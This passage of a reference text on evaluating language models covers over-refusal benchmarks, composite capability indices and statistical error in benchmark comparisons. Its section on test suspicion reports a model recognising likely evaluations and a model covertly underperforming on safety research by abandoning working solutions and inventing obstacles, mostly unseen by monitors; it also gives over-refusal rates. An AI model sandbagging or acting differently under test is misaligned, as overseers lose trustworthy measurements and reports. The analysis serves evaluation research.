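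At 1.8%, more than 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts would be toxic, though the true number is smaller because the share of toxic candidates was below 10%. The hard subset has only about 1,000 prompts, which Cui and colleagues chose because several leading models had refused them. Toxic prompts that slipped through would be especially likely to end up there, so some of the "over-refusals" on the hard subset may well be correct. For example, one prompt asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area safely and legally for a demonstration, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should refuse it.

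Two models with the same HarmBench score may be safe in quite different ways, because a quarter of the benchmark's prompts concern copyright. A model that refused every dangerous request but reproduced every protected text would score 75%, the same as one that respected copyright but helped with a third of the dangerous requests. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests predicted unseen results clearly better than any with a single ability, with a prediction error of 0.258 compared with 0.322.

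### Which sets still separate models

The older sets are close to saturation for leading models. Stewart and colleagues audited a version of HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite, in June 2026. In that version, models passed on average 92% to 94% of each of three sets of harmful prompts, including the unsafe half of XSTest. HarmBench was harder, with a pass rate of 67%, though a response passed only if both judges gave it full marks.

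XSTest's safe half became too easy even earlier. Cui and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the questions in it. On the hard subset of their own benchmark, refusal rates that year ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 43.8%. Because that subset consists of prompts that models had already refused, it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would be refused.

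These sets can still show whether fine-tuning has damaged a small model, as HarmBench did for Mellum2, if the prompts were not in the training data. Lu and colleagues trained on all 250 safe XSTest prompts and then tested on XSTest, so an improvement on the other four over-refusal benchmarks would be much better evidence for their method.

### Suspicion of a test and silent underperformance

Both rates reflect a model's behavior in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. A blunt harmful question with no history or context looks like a benchmark item, and a model that recognizes it may be more careful than usual. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved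 differently as a result, and the institute's evaluation was not a refusal benchmark. But if such a model is more cautious when it suspects a test, benchmarks will understate its harmful compliance and overstate its over-refusal.

A model can also withhold help without refusing. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

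Ordinary safety graders would miss this behavior because the response contains neither a refusal nor harmful help. XSTest counts any direct attempt as full compliance, however inaccurate the answer, and OpenAI's own monitors mostly failed to detect the behavior. OpenAI found the gap by giving the model equivalent work under two descriptions and scoring the quality of the results. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

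## Putting different scores on one scale

A balanced refusal score needs a weight for how bad one mistake is compared with another. A composite score across task families needs many such weights, and most studies don't mention them. Suppose a model passes 70% of its code problems, wins 70% of its chat comparisons, earns 70% of the points on a medical rubric and averages 7 out of 10 for its stories. The pass rate depends on how hard the problems are, and the win rate depends on the baseline model. Experts chose the rubric's point values, and a response can score below zero. The story grade is a judge's opinion on a scale that starts at 1.

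Averaging the four numbers assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on any other. Even with equal weights, benchmarks on which models' scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If models range from 20% to 80% on code but only from 70% to 75% on a medical test, the code scores largely determine the ranking.

Even within one benchmark, equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

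### Correcting for guesses

One difference between scales is easy to remove. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on four-option questions, but 0% on code. The usual correction subtracts the chance floor and stretches the remaining range back to 100%:

**corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)**

The formula assumes that a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The model's expected score is then k + (1 − k) × floor, and solving for k gives the correction.

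| | Four-option questions | Code | Plain average | Four-option questions, corrected | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 60 | 72.5 | 80.0 | **70.0** |
| Model B | 75 | 71 | **73.0** | 66.7 | 68.8 |

The correction changes the overall winner from B to A, because A's lead on the four-option questions grows from 10 points to 13.3 while B's lead on code stays at 11. It never changes the order of models within a single benchmark, because it adjusts every model's score in the same way.

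Models don't always guess blindly. If a model can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two, it scores 50% on those questions, and the formula treats this as knowing a third of the answers. The correction can also give strange results for models that fail to follow the format. The base models that averaged 8.5% on GPQA would get −22%, which is a poor measure of how much science they know.

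### Scaling by the best and worst model

A grade from 1 to 10 has no baseline score for random guessing, so some studies use *min-max scaling* instead. The lowest score among the tested models becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall in between. A model's scaled score therefore depends on which other models are tested.

Suppose model A scores 60 on code and 8.0 on writing, and model B scores 71 and 7.5. With only these two models, each gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie at 0.5. Now add a third model, which is worse than both on both tasks:

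| Third model's scores | A: code, writing | A's average | B: code, writing | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 20, writing 7.4 | 0.78, 1.00 | **0.89** | 1.00, 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Code 58, writing 2.0 | 0.15, 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00, 0.92 | **0.96** |

In the first row, the code scores run from 20 to 71, so B's 11-point lead is about a fifth of the range. The writing scores run from 7.4 to 8.0, so A's half-point lead is most of the range, and A wins. In the second row, the code range is narrow and the writing range is wide, so B wins, even though neither A nor B has changed.

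Scales with no upper limit have a similar problem. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from 117 models on 158 benchmarks. If a measure has no maximum, the paper divides each score by 1.25 times the best score so far, which puts the current leader at 80 out of 100. If a new model then beats the leader by 25%, the old leader drops from 80 to 64 even though its raw score hasn't changed.

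### Fixed reference points

Fixing the two ends of the scale in advance stops a third model from changing the result. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this while developing Beam, an open-weight model released in November. On each benchmark, the team chose a model whose performance it wanted to at least match, with score f, and a stronger target model, with score h. A result s then becomes:

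**scaled score = (s − f) / (h − f)**

A model that matches the lower reference scores 0, and one that matches the target scores 1. Scores can go below 0 or above 1, so a model that beats the target gets credit for it. The overall score averages the benchmarks within each category, such as safety or instruction following, and then averages the categories, so a category with ten benchmarks counts the same as a category with two.

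Choosing the references still means choosing weights. Suppose the code references are 50 and 80, and the writing references are 6.0 and 9.0. Model A averages 0.50 and model B 0.60. If the writing references are 7.0 and 8.0 instead, each point of the writing grade counts three times as much, and A leads by 0.67 to 0.60. Reflection AI raised its upper references as better models became available. According to the report, overall scores are comparable only if they use the same references.

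The upper end of the scale may have no natural value. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) note in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that random guessing gives a clear lower bound for accuracy, but a sensible high score is harder to define.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known weighted average of benchmarks is probably the Intelligence Index. Its current version, 5.0.1, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories and mixes nearly every kind of scoring signal:

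| Category | Benchmark | Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from rubric results and paired comparisons |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero if the agent breaks a safeguard |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers that meet every rubric criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests plus a judge's rubric, with zero for failing a blocking check |
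| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of tasks that pass all tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of tasks that pass all tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Share of physics answers that a grading program accepts |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% and 5% | Accuracy, and one minus the rate of invented answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of answers that a judge considers equivalent to the reference answer |

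AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The anchor model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1,000 and so gets 25%. A gain of 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points to the benchmark's score and 0.75 points to the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same weight, a model would have to solve 3.5 more of the 70 tasks to gain as much. This equivalence depends on the choice of divisor, and a divisor of 1,000 would have doubled the value of a rating point.

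The index changed a lot in 2026:

- In January, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and added knowledge work, physics and a test of invented answers.
- In June, version 4.1 dropped IFBench and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%.
- In August, version 4.1.1 replaced the models that grade three of the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings.
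- In September, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called saturated. Version 4.3 followed the same month with a newer Terminal-Bench.
- In October, version 5.0 removed four more benchmarks, added three and made the categories equal again. The November update only regraded CritPt.

Scores are therefore comparable only within the same version of the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 in June and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, but part of that difference could come from the new graders. The index also leaves out several task families covered in this reference. It has no refusal test, and the company runs HealthBench, IFBench and a legal benchmark separately.

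### Estimating one hidden ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't average scores. It estimates a single ability for each model from whichever benchmarks that model has taken. The approach comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts it to language models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

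**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. For example, two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

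In this formula, a percentage point counts for more near the top of a benchmark. On WeirdML, going from 50% to 59% requires an increase of about 5 ECI points, while going from 90% to 99% requires about 30, though a plain average would count both as nine-point gains.

Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can change the scores of older models. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to these anchors, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

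According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, up from 39 benchmarks in an earlier post. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. The benchmarks include GSM8K, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and a writing test, but apparently none that measures refusals. The index uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort.

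Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in a benchmark. About 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath had errors, so the highest possible score was about 57%. Epoch AI therefore adjusts a raw score of 40% to 70%.

The main advantage of this method is that no model has to take every test. A model needs only four scores between 10% and 90%, after the corrections. The weakness is that the formula makes up for missing scores by assuming that a single ability explains a model's results on every test. A specialized coding model with results only on coding benchmarks will have a high ECI even if it writes badly and knows no medicine. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this and says that its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the effect.

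### Ranks and win rates

A study can also avoid comparing points by keeping only the order of the models on each benchmark. It can then average each model's ranks or calculate its *win rate across benchmarks*, the share of all comparisons with other models in which that model scores higher. If every model has a score on every benchmark, the two methods give the same order, because a model's rank on a benchmark determines how many models it beats there. HELM, a public evaluation suite, uses win rates. Zhu and colleagues use them too, but their models have scores on different benchmarks, so a model's win rate also depends on which other models it was compared with.

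Ranks solve the problem of different units, but they discard the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40.

They also don't stop a third model from changing the order. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks:

| Tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after adding model 4 |
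|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 have ten wins each and model 3 has seven. Model 4 beats model 1 on three tasks but never beats model 2, so adding it puts model 2 ahead of model 1 by 19 wins to 16, even though the first three models stay in the same order on every task. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, which seems to be an error and doesn't affect the ranking.)

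A majority vote on each pair of models produces no overall winner here, because the results form a cycle. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Zhang and Hardt treat benchmarks as elections in which the tasks vote and the models are candidates. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

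- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on any third candidate. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- The method produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.

The win rate breaks the third condition, as the example of model 4 showed. Majority voting on pairs breaks the fourth, because it can rank model A above B, B above C, and C above A.

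The theorem applies only to methods that use ranks. It shows that each of these methods will fail on some set of rankings, but not how often such sets occur. A plain average of raw scores isn't affected, because adding a third model doesn't change A's or B's average, but averaging requires assuming that points on different benchmarks are comparable. Min-max scaling requires the same assumption, and adding a third model can still reverse the order of A and B.

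### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't measure how unstable a ranking is, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that use win rates. They measured diversity by how much the order of the models differed between tasks. They measured stability by searching for the seemingly harmless change that would disturb the overall ranking most.

To test averages, the researchers replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. To test win rates, they added weaker models and tracked changes in the top fifth of the ranking.

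More diverse benchmarks were less stable. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure of ranking change. Among those that use win rates, it was 0.61 or 0.50. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined very different tasks, the worst change moved one of the 100 models by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks are similar, the largest move was a third of the way down the list.

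This is an empirical pattern, not a theorem. It is less alarming than it looks, because the search could replace 99% of a task's labels, which almost removes the task from the average. If tasks rank the models differently, giving nearly all the weight to some of them is bound to change the ranking. But when the researchers kept at least half of the labels in every task, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move by about 45 places. A ranking that averages code, chat and safety therefore depends heavily on its weights, because it covers different things.

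### When the votes fit together

Arrow's last condition requires a method to handle every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the sets that cause trouble. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns in the rankings that guarantee a consistent result from majority voting on pairs while satisfying Arrow's other conditions. The study treats the metrics for one dataset, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters.

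Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be placed in a line so that, on each metric, models rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked one in either direction. On one set of questions about aging, three OpenAI models fit this pattern in the order newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, the older GPT-4 on brevity and GPT-3.5 on speed. If each metric gets one vote, the older GPT-4 beats each of the others two to one.

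Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one whole group above the other, though the metrics may disagree about which group is higher. Rankings are *distance-restricted* if no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models, which makes the rankings nearly identical. The proofs for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of metrics. The theorems for those two patterns date from 1948 and the 1960s, and the new work is mainly in testing whether benchmarks meet the conditions.

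Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on 57 subjects from the HELM version of MMLU. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but in only 33% of those that included speed or response length. The accuracy metrics were four slightly different ways of matching the same answers, so their agreement is unsurprising.

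Majority voting often works even without these patterns. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets showed any of them, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle. When no model beats all the others, the researchers suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

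These guarantees apply to one dataset at a time, so combining datasets requires another rule. The tests also used small sets of models, and larger sets were less likely to meet the conditions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the conditions hold when code, medical and safety scores are treated as voters. If safety scores fell as coding scores rose, the outcome might well depend on which models were chosen.

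### One main factor or several

Combining benchmark scores into a single number makes more sense if the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together.

Several recent studies find one dominant factor. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explains 75% of the variation. An earlier study, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a main factor that explains 65.6% and a smaller second factor. The same paper describes a study of 29 models on HELM that found three factors.

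*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include instruction following, ethical judgment and graduate-level reasoning. They don't always group tasks by the usual families or formats. A test about legal contracts shares a factor with one about paraphrases in the news. GPQA's graduate-level science questions and TriviaQA's trivia questions belong to different factors, although both are question-answering tests.

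Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. The studies that found one factor kept a factor only if it explained more of the variation in scores than a factor from random data would. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule and rotated the factors so that each depended on fewer tasks. Such rotation tends to spread a general ability over several factors. Their tasks were also more varied.

The choice of models matters even more. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark's results span several years, because a new model beats a much older one at almost everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a related problem. Many of the scores needed for the analysis are missing, because developers no longer run early benchmarks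 on new models and the later benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out.

Even with a correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders, if scores are roughly normally distributed. Removing the main factor also leaves a pattern that Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names after Anthropic's Claude models.

### A single number or a profile

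The evidence supports using a single number for broad comparisons between very different models. The ECI is a reasonable way to judge whether this year's best model is more capable than one from two years ago, and averaging over many benchmarks makes it less sensitive to a flaw in any one of them. A development team also needs some rule for choosing between dozens of versions, and Reflection AI used its overall score.

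The case for a single score is much weaker when models are close together. Maimon and colleagues compare two models that have Arena ratings of 1,322 and 1,316 but quite different strengths. A law firm and a software company might reasonably choose different models, and the ratings would not help either of them decide. A *profile*, which reports a separate score for each task family, would show how the models' strengths differ.

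A single number is least useful for measuring how fine-tuning changed one model. The main factor describes differences between models that vary in size, age and developer, so one model's scores may not all move together when its developer trains it further. In JetBrains's RL stage for Mellum2, the AIME score rose by 11.8 points, while the share of HarmBench requests that the model didn't help with fell by 14.7 points. An equal average of the two would have dropped by only 1.5 points, hiding both changes. The main factor wouldn't reveal the HarmBench decline either, because the large indices contain hardly any safety tests.

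Reporting a profile has drawbacks too. Readers have more numbers to weigh, and a developer can draw attention to whichever ones look best. A composite with published weights makes that harder, provided the developer chose the weights before seeing the results. A study can also publish both, as Reflection AI partly does. The company used one overall score to guide Beam's development, but its report gives separate safety scores for harmful and harmless requests. The model refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones.

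## Comparing changes across task families in one study

Even studies that publish separate scores tend to summarize them in a sentence such as "the method raised code scores by 6 points and lowered chat scores by 3". Readers then conclude that the method did more good than harm. That conclusion requires both changes to be larger than chance would produce, and each grader to score the model's responses the same way before and after training. It also depends on how much weight each family gets.

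### How grader errors shrink a gain

Suppose a grader accepts a share f of the bad responses (its false positive rate) and rejects a share m of the good ones (its false negative rate). If "true" is the real share of good responses, the grader accepts (1 − m) × true good responses and f × (1 − true) bad ones. Adding the two gives:

**observed = f + (1 − f − m) × true**

The measured change is therefore the real change multiplied by 1 − f − m. Gupta and Joshi use this formula for rewards in training, but it applies equally to benchmark scores. The table applies the MATH-500 error rates from their survey to a model whose true score rises from 60% to 70%.

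| Checker | f | m | Score before | Score after | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% | 53.8% | 62.7% | 9.0 points |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 68.7% | 5.0 points |

Both of the language model's scores are within four points of the true scores because its false positives and false negatives partly cancel, but the gain measured from them is only half the real gain.

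Errors by chat judges also shrink measured changes. If a judge picks the worse response in 20% of comparisons, a model whose true win rate falls from 50% to 40% appears to fall only to 44%. A method that raised the true mathematics score by 10 points and lowered the true chat win rate by 10 could therefore appear to raise the first by 9 and lower the second by 6.

Constant error rates reverse the direction of a change only if f and m add up to more than 1. A team that knows both rates can undo the shrinkage by subtracting f from each score and dividing by 1 − f − m. But for the language model in the table, the divisor is about 0.5, so the correction doubles both the gain and the random error.

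The grader's chance of a mistake depends on the response's format and on the model that wrote it, but the formula assumes it depends only on whether the response is good. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. If a model's true accuracy improves from 60% to 70% while m, the share of correct answers the grader rejects, rises from 5% to 15%, its score rises only from 57% to 59.5%, even with no false positives.

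False positives can create the opposite illusion. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of bad responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. At those rates, and with no false negatives, the weak model would score 73% and the stronger one 93% if both were right 60% of the time.

### When training changes the format

CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, shows how badly such a shift can distort a result. The model learns to imitate its own responses to a prompt that asks it to be concise. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH-500 was 59% shorter. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports the accuracy before and after under several scorers:

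| Scorer | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for "Answer:", compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% | 35.05% | 84.17% |
| Also looks in a box, compares text | 78.15% | 85.70% | 71.73% | 84.55% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | 94.53% | 91.00% |
| Math-Verify, with a second search for "Answer:" | 96.4–97.1% | 96.2% | 94.5–95.3% | 96.5% |

The smaller model gained 66 points, gained 8, lost 3 or hardly changed, depending on the scorer. The trained model's concise style uses less LaTeX, such as 1/2 where the original model wrote a LaTeX fraction, so simple text comparison works better. The trained model also follows the instruction to end with "Answer:" more often, without boxing the answer. Math-Verify extracts numbers in that position but misses many other answers, such as names and option letters, so the model's score under Math-Verify fell.

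The post recommends applying the same scorer to every row. This is essential, because comparing the original model under the first scorer with the trained model under Math-Verify would show a gain of 74 points. But it isn't enough, because Math-Verify still showed a drop of more than 3 points between the two versions of the 8B model, and nearly all of that drop disappeared once the grader could parse the new format.

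### Medical answers with two kinds of score

Word-overlap scores and a judge's scores can also lead to different conclusions about whether a method helped. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues, 2026) divided a large set of instructions into 17 topics and trained a separate *adapter* (a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model) for each topic. It compared these with a single adapter trained on all the instructions.

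The specialized adapter scored lower on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer and its reference share the same words in the same order, by 0.010 on medical genetics and 0.002 on clinical medicine. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers in 53% of comparisons on medical genetics and 58% on clinical medicine. The team suggests that the answers were better but worded differently from the references.

That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Each win rate comes from only 100 comparisons, so its standard error is about 5 points. Across the 17 topics, the win rates have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which is about what chance alone would produce. The judge's results therefore give little reason to think the adapters helped more on medicine than on other topics.

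The two signals agree much better when the adapters are compared with a model retrained in full. Against that model, the medical adapters had higher overlap and won 61% and 64% of comparisons. This agreement makes it less likely that a fault in one signal explains the result.

### Different margins of error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, so a different set would give a somewhat different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of correct answers and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give.

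| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 80% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, both contests of one year | 30 | 7.3 points | ±14.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 |

GSM8K has more questions than HumanEval, so a real gain of 4 points on GSM8K would probably be detectable, while an equally large loss on HumanEval would look like noise. A study with both changes could then wrongly report that its method improved mathematics without harming code.

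The number of questions can also overstate how precise a score is. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found that the standard errors in typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small.

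### Comparing the same questions

Most mixed studies test both versions of a model on the same questions but compare only the two averages, which wastes information. A *paired* comparison uses the questions that only one version gets right, because the others don't help to tell the versions apart.

Suppose a method raises a model's HumanEval total from 131 problems to 141, a gain of 6.1 points. If the two results came from separate sets of problems, the margin would be ±8.1 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But if b is the number of problems that only the new version solves, and c the number that only the old one solves, then:

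**standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

If the new version solves 15 problems that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved, it gains 6.1 points with a standard error of 2.7 points and a margin of ±5.3, so chance is a less likely explanation. If the counts are 25 and 15, the gain is the same but the margin is ±7.5, so the interval includes zero. A reader can't tell these cases apart unless the study publishes b and c or the result for every question.

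### Running the test and the training again

Sampling is another source of error. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these comparisons.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs of the same model. Changing the computing cluster moved one model's score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs. The team recommends at least ten runs on a benchmark this small.

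Several published gains disappeared when measured this way. Three Open-RS models had published gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, they averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for the model they were trained from. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, averaged 37.0% and improved consistently across benchmarks.

Repeated runs can't make up for having few questions. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, answering each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the test also doesn't show whether training a second model with the same method would give the same result.

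### Six families, six chances of a false alarm

Suppose a method has no effect, and a study tests it on six task families at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly shows an effect is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 14 benchmarks, it is about 51%.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated all six comparisons between four equally good models. At least one comparison gave a false positive in 19% of simulations. The rate was below the 26% expected from independent tests because comparisons that share a model tend to give false positives together. Tests on different benchmarks share no questions, so 26% is probably closer for a study of six task families.

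The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a change has to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so the paired HumanEval gain of 6.1 points would no longer be significant. Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result and a slightly looser one to each result after that, stopping at the first failure. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro and found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs. Only three remained significant under either correction.

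These corrections guard against false claims of a change, but they also make a real loss easier to miss. If a method lets a model solve 10 new HumanEval problems but makes it fail 10 it used to solve, the average change is zero with a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the method could still have harmed coding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by setting in advance the largest change that would count as negligible. A study can then claim "no loss" only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

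### Does instruction tuning cost coding ability?

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven coding models. They found an "instruction-tuning tax", in which tuned models were usually better at completing a function from a written description but worse at *infilling* (supplying missing code between existing lines). After instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 73.3% to 54.9% on an infilling version of HumanEval but rose from 51.8% to 57.5% on BigCodeBench, a completion benchmark.

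That model's infilling loss is well beyond what chance would explain. Of 1,033 problems, the base model solved 200 that the tuned model missed, and the tuned model solved 10 that the base model missed. Chang and colleagues ran 35 paired tests, of which 27 were significant at the 5% level and 23 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and saw infilling generally decline during tuning, which makes it more likely that the tuning caused the loss.

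Other results in the paper are less reliable. The paper reports its largest relative loss on this benchmark for the smallest DeepSeek model, whose score fell from 62.0% to 24.1%. But the paired counts for the same model show 103 problems that only the tuned version solved and 48 that only the base version solved, which would be a gain of about 5 points. The two results can't both come from the same graded outputs. The team may have cleaned up the outputs differently for each analysis.

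The paper also uses ClassEval, a set of Python classes, to contrast the two skills. The same 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 82.5% to 78.8% on infilling and rose from 36.1% to 63.6% on completion. The infilling test requires an exact match with the original line, while the completion test runs the code, so a different but working line would lose credit only on infilling. The losses on benchmarks that run the code are better evidence of a tax, but none of these results shows whether the tax outweighs the gains.

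Munjal and colleagues claim more broadly that base models often beat tuned ones in mathematics and medical calculation. In their tests without worked examples, the tuned Llama3-70B trailed its base version by 6.8 points on MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations. This gap can't be attributed to tuning alone, because the base models began each attempt with a different likely first token, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Each model had 20 attempts per problem, so more varied attempts could raise the base models' scores.

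### Medical and legal training and the cost to safety

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three small models on medical, legal or financial data, then tested them with 200 HarmBench prompts and TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs. Paramkusham trained each configuration three times.

An early version of the study reported that legal training had destroyed Llama 3.2 1B's safety, with harmful compliance rising from 13.0% to 70.2%. But the keyword grader missed refusals because the trained model often wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the grader's list used a straight one. Once Paramkusham corrected the grader and rescored the saved responses, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%.

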